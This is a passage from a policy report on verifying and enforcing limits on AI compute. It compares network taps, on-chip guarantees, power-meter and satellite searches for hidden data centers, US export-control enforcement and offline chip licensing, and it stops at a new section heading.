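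Rerunning the declared work does not prove that the chips did nothing else. The taps help because a hidden job usually needs data from outside and has to send its results somewhere, which produces traffic that the operator can't explain. The verifier could also order the operator to fill the servers' memory with random data, then demand random pieces of it within a deadline too short for the operator to fetch them from elsewhere. A server that passes has no room left for a hidden model. Filling the working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling the servers' disks would take hours.

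The operator might still get information past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks jamming and filters could realistically keep such leaks below a few thousand bits per second. At 1,000 bits per second, copying out a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters would take about 250 years. But the same link could carry about 20 words of text per second, so this defence works much better against hidden training than against hidden use of a model.

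### Records from inside the chip's enclosure

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes collecting the evidence on the chip instead, with firmware that occasionally saves the model snapshots described earlier. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove to inspectors how it produced the weights in a snapshot. A snapshot that matched no declared run would expose hidden training. The proof is a variant of "proof of learning", a technique for showing that someone carried out a training run, and the paper leaves parts of it as open research problems.

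*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a second processor, the guarantee processor, which would share a tamper-proof enclosure with one or more AI chips. All instructions and data going to or from the AI chips would pass through it. It could sign statements about the chips' work without revealing the underlying data, and its firmware could optionally enforce rules on the chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that it would need a reliable clock, a secure source of random numbers and its own protection in case someone breached the enclosure. The guarantee processor is still a design, and its security would depend on the kind of enclosure that Baker and colleagues list as an open problem.

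### On-chip and off-chip designs compared

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. One uses security features in the chips, two use devices outside the chips (network taps and physical sensors), and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviewed staff and intelligence agencies). They believe each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance largely on its own. However, they expect a cheater could currently get around all three technical layers.

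The table compares four technical designs, drawing on their analysis and on Cankaya's. They count the guarantee processor as a kind of network tap, but it has its own row here because it shares an enclosure with the chip.

| Design | Readiness | Secrecy | Tamper resistance | Older chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the chip | Secure start-up is common; trustworthy workload records are not available | Good if the chip releases only agreed facts | The owner has the chip, and a rival state may distrust its maker | Poor: many may need replacing |
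| Guarantee processor | Design only | Good in principle: it encrypts what leaves the enclosure | Depends on an enclosure that nobody has yet perfected | Limited: the strongest versions need new hardware around the chip |
| Network taps and re-running | Many parts exist, but not the whole system | Taps release only hashes; re-running exposes samples to the verifier's machines | Needs guards, cameras and inspections | Good |
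| Power sensors | Tests on single chips and in simulations | Good for a slow meter; a fast probe may reveal details of a model | The verifier can protect the sensor, but the operator can reshape the load | Good |

On-chip features could eventually give the most exact evidence because they are closest to the computation, but off-chip devices are easier to add to the millions of chips already in use.

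### Can outside devices replace chip features?

Cankaya argues that governments should stop trying to build complex chips that two rival states can both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits, and even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Under the MIRI design, both sides need to trust only parts without any logic, such as the glass splitters that copy a light signal, and each side can check everything else with its own machines. A treaty that admits inspectors to declared sites could protect these devices with guards and cameras. A cheat would also have to avoid detection every time, since being caught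 once would be enough to expose it.

This is a strong argument for a treaty between rivals that covers a few dozen very large data centers. It is weaker where the enforcer already trusts the chipmaker, as the United States may when it enforces export controls on American chips. In that case, a signed report from the chip could spare the enforcer from installing and guarding equipment in another country.

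Cost also matters more at small sites. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent, but nobody has built the system, so its actual cost is unknown. At roughly $50,000 per chip, 1 per cent is $5 million for a site with 10,000 chips. For a cluster of 100 chips it is $50,000, which would pay a round-the-clock guard less than $6 an hour for one year. A cap on training could exempt such a cluster, since it would need years to reach 10^25 FLOP. A rule about which models people may run could not exempt it, and would have to cover tens of thousands of small sites. Chip features would be much cheaper to extend to that many sites, provided the chips had them from the start.

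The most serious objection from operators is the risk to secrecy, because the re-run puts model weights and customers' data on machines that the verifier has supplied. Cankaya accepts that a leak of just a few bits could matter. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, would remove the need for those machines, but they are still slow. In one test, an A100 took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (pieces of text), which the chip can normally compute in under a second. That may be fast enough for a few hundred random checks, but not for checking everything a data center does.

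## Finding undeclared data centers by power use and satellite images

Power meters, network taps and re-runs are useful only if inspectors know where the chips are. No chip feature can reveal an undeclared site if the chips there never report, so inspectors have to look for signs that the owner can't remove without shutting the chips down, mainly the electricity they use and the heat they give off.

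### How the signs fade with size

A very large data center is hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, points out that a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. Such a site needs transmission lines, which are visible even in publicly available satellite images. Satellite images can also show construction. Nearly all the power turns into heat, so the site needs a lot of cooling equipment.

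Cooling equipment is the best visual clue, because the building may look like a warehouse. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although its servers fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building is suspicious. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about 1 MW and can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units look like ordinary air conditioning.

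Smaller sites are also harder to identify by their power use. By one estimate, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a site drawing 0.1 MW, the load of the container, blends in with millions of medium-sized businesses.

### What satellite searches have found

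The 10 MW limit for satellites comes from a single experiment. In 2025, Joshua Clymer published a program that classifies buildings as data centers or something else. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data center in the sample above 10 MW and missed the only four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. A program that recognised half of all small sites would still miss all four about once in 16 tries. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that the experiment shows recognition is possible at 10 MW but doesn't rule it out for smaller sites.

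A perfect score on real data centers also doesn't measure false alarms. If a program wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States, inspectors would have 5,900 false leads. A score on ordinary data centers also may not hold for hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out if they are actively concealed.

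Epoch AI has searched more broadly. Its *Methodology* describes how its researchers find sites through news reports and satellite images, then work out the details from more images, building permits and company disclosures. As of November 2025, the sites they had located held about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute. That is a minimum, because they looked only for large, visible sites. The list has grown since, and *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in August 2026.

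Still, 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many smaller data centers, meaning those below 100 MW, could add up to a significant amount of compute. That threshold is ten times the size at which Clymer's program began to fail. Public searches therefore fall well short of what satellites might achieve. They also benefit when companies announce their projects and apply for permits, which the owner of a secret site would avoid doing.

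Thermal images can show whether a site is running. In December 2025, the satellite company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, in which the cooling systems and substations stand out. The site belongs to a bitcoin mining company. Bitcoin mines and AI data centers both give off heat, so someone would still have to visit to find out which kind of site it was.

### Training spread over many small sites

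A 10 MW limit would be good enough if a forbidden training run needed one huge data center, but distributed training may remove that need. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates after every step, so developers put them in one building with very fast connections. In low-communication training, each site has its own copy of the model and trains it on a share of the data for many steps. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of their changes, average them, and continue from the result.

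The best-known methods of this kind belong to the DiLoCo family. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) explains that they could in theory work over a connection of less than 100 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than the links inside a data center.

A developer who spreads a training run across several sites needs more compute or gets a worse model. The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which makes their average less useful, and this effect grows with the number of sites. Each site also needs enough chip memory to hold a whole copy of the model, unless several sites share one copy over slow connections.

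No published distributed training run has come near the legal thresholds. The largest that Rahman found, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Rahman's simulator predicts that distributed runs can exceed every existing or proposed threshold, but Rahman fitted it to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extrapolated to up to 250 times as many. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain.

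Ansari warns that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade, which could have serious consequences for enforcement. Ansari also cites a broader objection from Mueller, who sees AI compute as "just distributed computing". On that view, governing AI compute would require control over networked computers in general, which is unrealistic.

Rahman concludes more narrowly that small enough sites would escape detection by heat and electricity use, and that monitoring internet traffic would probably fail too. Rahman would instead rely on chip registries, whistleblowers, ordinary intelligence work and limits on how much compute and memory an owner may leave unregistered. Baker and colleagues agree that whistleblower programmes and chain-of-custody checks could still work against small clusters.

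### Looking for steady loads on the grid

In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) disputes the claim that small sites escape electrical detection. Parshall starts with a site of 16 H100s, the most that the MIRI draft treaty would let an owner leave unregistered. In use, each chip and its share of the server draw about 1 kilowatt (kW). Parshall assumes that cooling adds 60 per cent, which brings the site to about 26 kW, as much as 20 American households. A private house is an unlikely hiding place because the site could overload the transformer that serves the house.

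A 26 kW load is not unusual for a business. About 943,000 US commercial buildings, or 16 per cent, average more than 25 kW. A training site stands out because its load is so steady. Engineers measure steadiness by the load factor, which is the average load divided by the peak. A site that trains day and night has a load factor close to 1, compared with about 0.5 for a shop that closes at night. Parshall found that only six of 796 metered buildings averaging at least 50 kW had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month.

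If the same share applied to all 943,000 buildings, about 7,100 would look like a training site. The US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so an agency of that size could visit them all in three months. But the 796 buildings were mostly universities and public buildings, and none averaged between 25 and 50 kW, the range for a 16-chip site. They may also include few of the cold stores and telephone exchanges that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to mask training sites. Their conclusion about small loads looks too pessimistic given this result, but a sample of ordinary businesses could show otherwise.

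The data for such a search largely exist. About 85 per cent of US commercial meters are smart meters, most of which record use at least hourly. Utilities have done similar searches for other reasons. Sacramento's municipal utility sent police lists of customers with high consumption to help find cannabis growers. By 2023, it was flagging anyone who averaged more than about 3.8 kW, a seventh of the load of a 16-chip site. That figure comes from filings in a lawsuit against the utility, so using meter data this way may be harder legally than technically, though Parshall notes that American law protects commercial customers less strongly than households.

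An operator could imitate a business's daily pattern of power use by shutting down at night, but would then need about twice as many chips to finish the training run in the same time.

Faster instruments might catch a site as it switches on, but for now ordinary meter records are more promising. Parshall tested the faster method by adding the load of a 16-chip site to real recordings from the Caltech campus. At the meter of one building, a detector caught at least 98 per cent of the switch-ons, with no more than 2.5 false alarms a week. At the supply for much of the campus, which is nearly as large as a typical feeder (a line from a local substation to its customers), detection from the total load was no better than chance. False alarms are an even bigger obstacle to a national search, because one a day on each of the United States' about 200,000 feeders would add up to six million a month.

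### British Columbia's search for stolen power

A site that bypasses its meter won't appear in those records, but an energy balance may reveal it. The utility measures the power going into a feeder, then subtracts what customers' meters record and what the lines should lose as heat. Suppose 6,000 kW goes in, the meters record a total of 5,800 kW, and engineers expect the lines to lose 170 kW. Either someone is using the remaining 30 kW without paying for it, or the records are wrong.

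Parshall's main precedent is BC Hydro, the public utility of British Columbia. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of its electricity a year. Parshall estimates from police files that they ran some 4,000 sites drawing 20 to 40 kW each, about as much as a 16-chip site. BC Hydro gave its customers smart meters, analysed the readings and sent investigators to suspicious addresses. By the end of 2015 it also had 9,116 measuring points on its network, about six per feeder, for energy balancing. BC Hydro says it reduced theft by more than 80 per cent.

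The case shows that a utility can find thousands of hidden loads of this size. It is weaker evidence that energy balancing works, because theft had been falling since 2012 and balancing across the feeders began only around 2015. The smart meters and the analysis of their readings probably caused most of the decline.

Energy balancing is also limited by how well engineers know the normal losses. China's State Grid pays special attention to districts that lose more than 7 per cent of their power in a month. Parshall calculates that if a district normally loses 3 per cent, a theft of 26 kW would raise its losses above 7 per cent only if its total load averaged less than about 650 kW.

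A more basic problem is that the method finds only unbilled power. A training site that pays for its electricity adds equally to the power supplied and the power billed, and a well-funded developer has little reason to steal. BC Hydro also had a reason to look, because it was losing about 100 million Canadian dollars a year. A utility makes money from a training site that pays its bills, so a regulator would have to order the search.

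### Sites behind a larger customer's meter

The hardest sites to find on the grid are those that share a meter with a much larger customer, such as a factory. Parshall assumes that this host must use at least five times as much power as the hidden site, because a smaller host's power use would rise noticeably. About 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide 16 H100s. Meter data can narrow the search to these hosts, but inspectors then have to visit some of them at random.

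Let N be the number of possible hosts, S the number of hidden sites in the training run, g the desired chance of finding at least one, and d the chance that a visit to the right host succeeds. As long as one pass over the hosts is enough, the number of visits needed is:

k = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] / d

Parshall estimates that a run of 10^26 FLOP would need 131 sites of 16 chips to finish within two years. Inspectors who never overlook a site would have to visit 2.3 per cent of the hosts to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of these sites. That is about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year. They would need more visits if they did not know the size of the sites, because they would also have to search for larger ones.

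| Size of run | 16-chip sites needed | Visits a year if inspectors know the site size | Visits a year if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,100 | 40,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,650 | 6,750 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

Larger training runs are easier to find because they need more sites. The MIRI draft treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, but a run of that size needs so few sites that it would be hard to find. On the same assumptions, two 16-chip sites could complete it in two years, and inspectors would need about 91,000 visits a year to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one of them.

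The figures in the table are also optimistic. If inspectors overlooked half of the sites they visited, they would need twice as many visits. The rule about hosts doesn't always hold either. Parshall tested a simple alarm for a lasting rise of 20 per cent in monthly consumption, and estimates that it would miss 17 to 26 per cent of the sites whose hosts were too small to hide them. Allowing for those misses multiplies the number of visits by 1.9 for 16-chip sites. With both corrections, finding a 10^26 run would take about 10,000 visits a year, which is still feasible. Finding a 10^25 run would take more than 90,000, three times as many as OSHA makes.

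Finding one site out of 131 would not stop the run, but it would give investigators serial numbers, payment records and people to question. Parshall expects each site to need about one hands-on repair a year. The repairers, the electricians who install the site and the hosts who let it in could each report it, which is another reason to combine inspections with a whistleblower programme.

### A run of 10^27 FLOP

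At the other extreme, a developer could put the whole run in one place. Parshall calculates that 20,000 H100s could perform 10^27 operations in about two years. This assumes the chips average 40 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed, or about 80 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed. At 40 per cent of the 16-bit peak, the developer would need about 40,000 chips to finish in the same time. Parshall's assumption therefore favours the evader, who has fewer chips to hide. The table makes the same assumption, so a less efficient evader would need about twice as many sites, and inspectors would need about half as many visits.

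The 20,000 chips would draw about 32 MW. Parshall estimates that only about 50 industrial sites in the United States, including refineries, steel mills and semiconductor plants, use enough power to hide that load. Inspectors could visit all of them.

A separate building would be visible to satellites, and Parshall describes sites above about 10 MW as "readily detectable" by satellite. Parshall cites Koopmanschap and Barten for this, so the claim rests on Clymer's one experiment and doesn't account for deliberate concealment. The claim is still plausible for the United States, where a new building with a 32 MW grid connection would leave plenty of paperwork.

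### Is power too weak a signal?

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues suggested looking for secret data centers by their energy use, either with grid data obtained by spying or with measuring devices on the grid. As a precedent, they pointed to economists who had compared China's electricity consumption with its reported growth. Scher and Thiergart replied that distributed training would defeat this approach. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, about as much as 5,500 American homes, which they judged "likely too small of a footprint" to reveal the cluster. Parshall claims to be able to find sites with less than 1/300 as many chips.

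The two sides disagree mainly about who controls the electricity meters. Scher and Thiergart consider a government trying to deceive another government. It could order its utilities to withhold or falsify their data, use existing data centers (about 500 worldwide had more than 10 MW of capacity), or supply its own power. They note that a single naval reactor can produce tens of megawatts or more. Parshall considers a government searching its own territory, with meter data it trusts and cooperative utilities. Parshall's study also assumes that inspectors already check every declared data center, and it leaves off-grid power for later work.

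Off-grid power is the most important omission, even within a cooperating country. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it a relatively easy way to avoid power monitoring at any scale. A generator needs fuel and may be seen or heard, and large American power producers must report their output monthly. But a small site with its own supply wouldn't appear in the meter data that Parshall's method uses, and the inspection estimates don't include such sites.

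More efficient chips will also make undeclared sites harder to detect by power use. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the power needed to run 16 H100-equivalents would fall from 26 kW to about 2.5 kW in five years, roughly what two households use. Parshall calculates that a site with the same computing capacity but newer, air-cooled Nvidia chips already needs only about 18 kW. A fixed threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would therefore become harder to enforce this way, unless a treaty also slowed chip development.

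Parshall's study supports starting with meter data when a country enforces a rule at home, because the data are easy to search and can rule out most buildings. Treaty partners might also share meter data, which the MIRI draft treaty describes as generally less sensitive than other intelligence. If a state refuses to share them, an enforcer has to rely on spies and on satellites, whose detection limit of about 10 MW is uncertain.

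Chip records could show how thorough the search needs to be. Even at Parshall's high utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 200 H100s two years. If a complete registry showed that fewer than 200 were missing, nobody would need to make 24,000 visits a year to look for such a run. Too many chips are still untraced for the records to narrow the search that far yet.

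## Enforcement in host states that refuse to cooperate

An enforcer usually needs the host government's help to inspect a data center abroad, read its electricity meter or see a foreign reseller's books. Chip features appeal to some governments partly because they might work without such help. How far they can do so depends on what the host state refuses and who made its chips.

### Degrees of refusal

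The mildest form of refusal is slow or grudging consent. Export Compliance Daily (2022) quotes Nazak Nikakhtar, a former US Commerce Department official, as saying that China's commerce ministry routinely "constrained" the department's end-use checks, sometimes giving officials only half a day to complete one.

A state can block all visits without announcing a policy. BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* includes unanswered requests to host-government agencies among the reasons checks fail.

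A state that actively protects violators could warn a smuggler that inspectors are coming, give a front company genuine registration papers, or order a utility to falsify its meter readings. Outsiders then can't rely on any official record from that country.

Finally, a state can ban chips that contain foreign controls, even if it has nothing to hide and is breaking no agreement. The ban keeps out the controls that were supposed to work without the state's cooperation.

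### Whose consent each mechanism needs

The table sorts the mechanisms by whose consent they need. The entries follow from how each one works.

| Mechanism | Host state | Site operator | What remains if they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying new chips and sanctioning sellers elsewhere | Not needed | Not needed | Works as before, but delivered chips keep running |
| Sales and customs records | Needed only for foreign resellers' books | Not needed | The exporter's own records |
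| Satellite images | Not needed | Not needed | Works as before, but only for large sites |
| Whistleblowers | Not needed | Not needed | Reports from people willing to take the risk |
| Electricity-meter data | Needed | Not needed | Whatever spies can obtain |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Needed if local law can forbid disclosure | Needed | Pressure on providers that want more American chips |
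| Data-center inspections | Needed | Needed | Views from outside the building |
| Power probes, network taps and re-runs | Needed | Needed | Nothing |
| Location pings | Can block the traffic | Must keep the chip online | A list of chips that do not reply |
| Offline licensing | Must let the chips in | Must buy them and apply for licences | Chips stop when their licences run out |

If neither the state nor the operator consents, only whistleblowers could reveal what a chip is computing. All the technical checks on workloads need both to agree.

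A Chinese company that wants American chips has a reason to let inspectors in, but its government may forbid inspections. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, many Chinese companies have blamed their government's policies for checks that BIS could not complete. An outside government can't easily tell whether that is the real reason.

### Listing companies that BIS cannot check

Under the October 2022 policy of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), described in Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, a company goes on the Unverified List if it has not completed an end-use check within 60 days of BIS's request. If the host government's lack of cooperation still prevents the check after another 60 days, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List. The restrictions escalate whether the company or its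 government is at fault, according to WSGR's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* (2022).

The Unverified List mainly adds paperwork. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that an exporter must get a signed statement from the listed company before shipping it goods that need no licence. The Entity List is much more serious because it normally cuts a company off from American suppliers.

The policy is harsh on companies that would have welcomed inspectors, but if BIS excused them, their government could refuse visits without consequence. When BIS announced the policy, it put 31 Chinese companies on the Unverified List, including the memory-chip maker YMTC. It later verified 27 companies and removed them from the list, so the threat may have led to some visits.

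The two deadlines add up to about four months, long enough for 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak to complete four training runs of 10^25 FLOP each. Listing a company doesn't affect the chips it already has. BIS also has to keep track of the deadlines, which is a concern given its record of overdue checks in China and Hong Kong.

### Making exports conditional

An exporting state can also set conditions before it lets chips leave. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga proposes allowing larger exports of chips with approved security features. The proposal builds on an American licence exception that let companies in many countries each import up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. In countries with a high risk of diversion, Burga would cut the limit to 200 for ordinary chips but keep it at 1,700 for chips with approved features. A smuggler who wanted 10,000 ordinary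 chips in a year would then need 50 shell companies instead of six.

To win approval, a chipmaker would have to show that a chip's features let BIS regularly verify its location, make it much less useful for forbidden work, or both. The features would also have to be hard to defeat, for example by forcing an attacker to spend time or money on each chip. BIS would judge each chip model individually, so it would not have to write detailed specifications for technology that does not exist yet.

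BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule that contained this exception, so the numbers are now only an illustration. The approach could still work for countries that want more chips than they can otherwise get. Burga would not extend it to China or Russia, because a determined state might defeat any of the features.

The United States allowed conditional exports to China in 2026, but the conditions for the H200 relied on tests before shipment, which need no consent from China, and on the buyers' own procedures. Conditions on buyers work only if the buyers are properly checked, and Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that an investigation found approved buyers with empty offices and unknown addresses.

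Outside states can also punish sellers in third countries, as BIS did when it put Megaspeed on the Entity List. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes that members go further by restricting exports of AI chips and the inputs for making them, using sanctions and visa bans, and disrupting the development of superintelligence "if needed". These measures can slow a state's AI development or increase the penalty for refusing, but they don't let inspectors see inside its data centers.

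### How offline licensing works

Offline licensing would let an outside state stop chips that are already inside a refusing country. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gives a simple design that uses only firmware:

1. The owner sends the regulator the identity numbers of its chips and applies for licences. An email would be enough, so the chips never have to be online.
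2. If the regulator approves, it signs a small file for each chip. The file contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock).
3. When the chip starts up, its firmware checks the signature and the identity number. It also checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
4. The chip permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
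5. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. Without one, it does no further work.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last an H100 about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

If a chip needs a new licence file to keep running, the regulator can stop it by not issuing the next one. An owner could evade a remote shut-off command by disconnecting the chip from the internet, but that wouldn't supply the missing licence. Among the mechanisms compared here, only licensing lets an outside state decide after delivery that a chip should stop. A limit on a chip's bandwidth would also keep working inside a refusing state, but the seller has to set it in advance.

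The length of a licence determines how quickly a refusal to renew it takes effect. Short licences are better for the regulator, but the chip has to record each one in memory that its owner can't reset. Petrie suggests using spare fuses, tiny links that the chip can burn out but not restore, and expects a chip to have perhaps tens or hundreds of them. If each licence used up one of 100 fuses, a chip that had to last five years would need licences of at least 18 days. If it restarted often, it would need longer ones, because in the simplest design a chip loses the rest of its licence when it is switched off.

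Alternatively, the chip could generate a new random number each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it, which would stop the owner from saving up licences in advance. If licences can be stored, an owner with 52 weekly licences could keep running the chip for a year after a cut-off, so Petrie would have regulators ask for attested proof that the chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

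### What licensing depends on

The chip has to withstand an owner who can take it apart. Petrie acknowledges that the firmware design is vulnerable to physical attacks, though these, like key extraction, would be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. An owner might tamper with the meter's wiring, disable the part that halts the chip, or restore old memory contents so that a used licence looks new. These attacks may be too difficult for a smuggler, but a government has laboratories, time and plenty of chips to practise on.

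A software flaw would again be worse, because it could remove the licence requirement from every chip at once. The chipmaker can fix the flaw in a new firmware version, but a refusing owner won't install it. The regulator can't force the update by withholding licences, because the chips no longer need them.

One response is to build many separate licence checks into the chip itself. Ansari describes a design with up to 10,000 small security blocks, each of which checks licences and controls some of the circuits the chip needs. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, but they would be spread across the chip with no protective enclosure. Ansari says this kind of metering still needs research and development.

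Ansari also argues that chips need only be tamper-evident, because the IAEA works to a similar standard. That is reasonable under a treaty with inspections. In a country that allows no visits, no outside inspector will see the broken casing, so the chips have to resist tampering.

Licensing also depends on keeping two signing keys secret. Someone who stole the regulator's key could issue licences for any chip, and someone with the chipmaker's firmware key could sign firmware that doesn't require a licence. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, so that one stolen key would not be enough. That would not protect the chipmaker's key or prevent an employee of the chipmaker from adding a hidden weakness to the firmware.

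Finally, customers have to buy the chips. Petrie thinks chipmakers might adopt licensing if it let them sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude, and gives China as a possible example. Burga advises against exporting even secured chips to China. Following that advice would remove the incentive in the case where a remote cut-off would matter most.

Chips that customers already have would need a firmware update to add licensing. Petrie estimated in 2024 that firmware licensing could be ready within a year, and wrote that the H100 appeared to have the necessary security features. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier access to future chips, but neither incentive would persuade someone who bought smuggled chips.

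### Nvidia's assurances

Nvidia has publicly ruled out this kind of control, saying in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for it to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip.

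Unlike the secret backdoors that Nvidia describes, offline licensing would be known to the buyer and would give the regulator no remote access to the chip or its data. But Nvidia's objections to single points of failure and to controls "beyond user control" do apply. If hackers or a political dispute stopped a regulator from issuing licences, honest customers' chips would stop working too. Nvidia could not keep its present assurance if it sold chips with offline licensing.

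Nor does the Chip Security Act settle the conflict, since it would not require a kill switch.

### China's response in 2025 and 2026

Nvidia was answering China as well as American policymakers. On July 31, 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned the company over the H20, a chip it sold in China. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, and demanded that Nvidia explain the "backdoor safety risks". The regulator's statement cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions and unnamed American experts who had said the technology was mature, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua (2025). Nvidia published its assurance in English and Chinese the following week, according to BusinessWorld's *Nvidia reiterates its chips have no backdoors, urges US against location verification*.

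The regulator did not distinguish much between tracking and shut-off, although the pings used for tracking can't shut a chip off. Two weeks later, after news that American officials had hidden trackers in chip shipments, a Xinhua commentary accused the United States of having the "instincts of a surveillance empire" (Reuters, *China Calls US a 'Surveillance Empire' on Chip-Shipment Tracking*, 2025). Chip features that only report information may therefore meet almost as much resistance as those that restrict use.

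China then limited foreign chips more broadly. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025) reports that new data centers with any state funding had to use Chinese AI chips. Those less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. In January 2026, officials asked some technology companies to halt orders for the H200, according to Fortune (2026). HotHardware's *China Allegedy Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports* reports that customs officers were also told to block the chips.

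The government partly relented in July, when Chinese AI companies were short of computing power. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that companies had to say how many H200s they needed and why, and that the total might be below 200,000. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw this as a temporary way to ease a training bottleneck while China pursued self-sufficiency. By August, the first chips had arrived under case-by-case import licences, but James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that Chinese-made chips had already taken over the market.

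Nvidia shipped licensed chips to China only briefly. On November 17, it said it had stopped, but did not explain why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several large Chinese companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to fear of foreign controls. China has cited cybersecurity, but it also wants to protect its own chip industry and would probably have limited imports anyway. Still, a government that restricts chips even when their maker says they have no kill switch is unlikely to welcome chips that openly have one. The July decision suggests China might accept some if it needed computing power badly enough.

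### Does hardware replace consent?

On-chip enforcement can replace a host state's consent only if the chips contain the necessary feature, their holder cannot defeat it, and the regulator can decide which chips to stop without visiting them.

In a transit country whose officials rarely check what resellers do, most of this is achievable. The buyers depend on American chips, so the United States can insist on the feature. If a smuggler moved 1,000 H100s to China with one week left on their licences, the chips could perform only about 2.4 × 10^23 operations at 40 per cent of peak before they stopped, about a fortieth of 10^25. The final user might defeat the lock, but would have to do it chip by chip unless it found a software flaw.

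Deciding which chips to stop is harder. A licence is a file, so a front company could keep applying for licences at the declared address and email them to China. The regulator would need a location ping or a visit to discover this. Visits are often possible in such countries, since a lax government may not mind them. For example, Singaporean officials took part in the check at Megaspeed. In these countries, hardware reduces the number of visits needed and limits the damage when a check comes too late, but the regulator still benefits from the host's help.

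Enforcement is much harder when a rival state holds imported chips. If Nvidia's assurance is true, the smuggled chips already in China have no licensing lock. If China did import chips with offline licensing, its government could help companies attack the chips and would have a strong reason to.

The regulator would also have to rely on what applicants told it about who was using the chips and for what. It could stop every chip in the country, but it would have little evidence to identify a forbidden training run. Even a complete cut-off could come too late if the chips had weeks left on their licences. Threatening a cut-off might help in negotiations, but carrying out the threat would give every other foreign buyer a reason to look for another supplier.

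On-chip enforcement won't work against a rival state that makes its own chips, because no foreign regulator controls what goes into them. Other states can still restrict its access to chipmaking machines and memory, and use satellites to look for large data centers. Ansari warns that by the time secure chip features are developed and widely used, chipmaking may no longer be as concentrated as it is now. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, reports that China plans to restrict exports of some of its own AI chip design technology, which suggests that it already considers that technology worth guarding.

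An outside state would need China's agreement to check what those chips compute. Even the MIRI treaty, which would have the United States and China develop tamper-resistant chip features together, initially gives inspectors continuing physical access to chips. Chan reports that in October the two governments were making progress on a much smaller first step, a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

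## Whether domestic regulation needs hardware mechanisms

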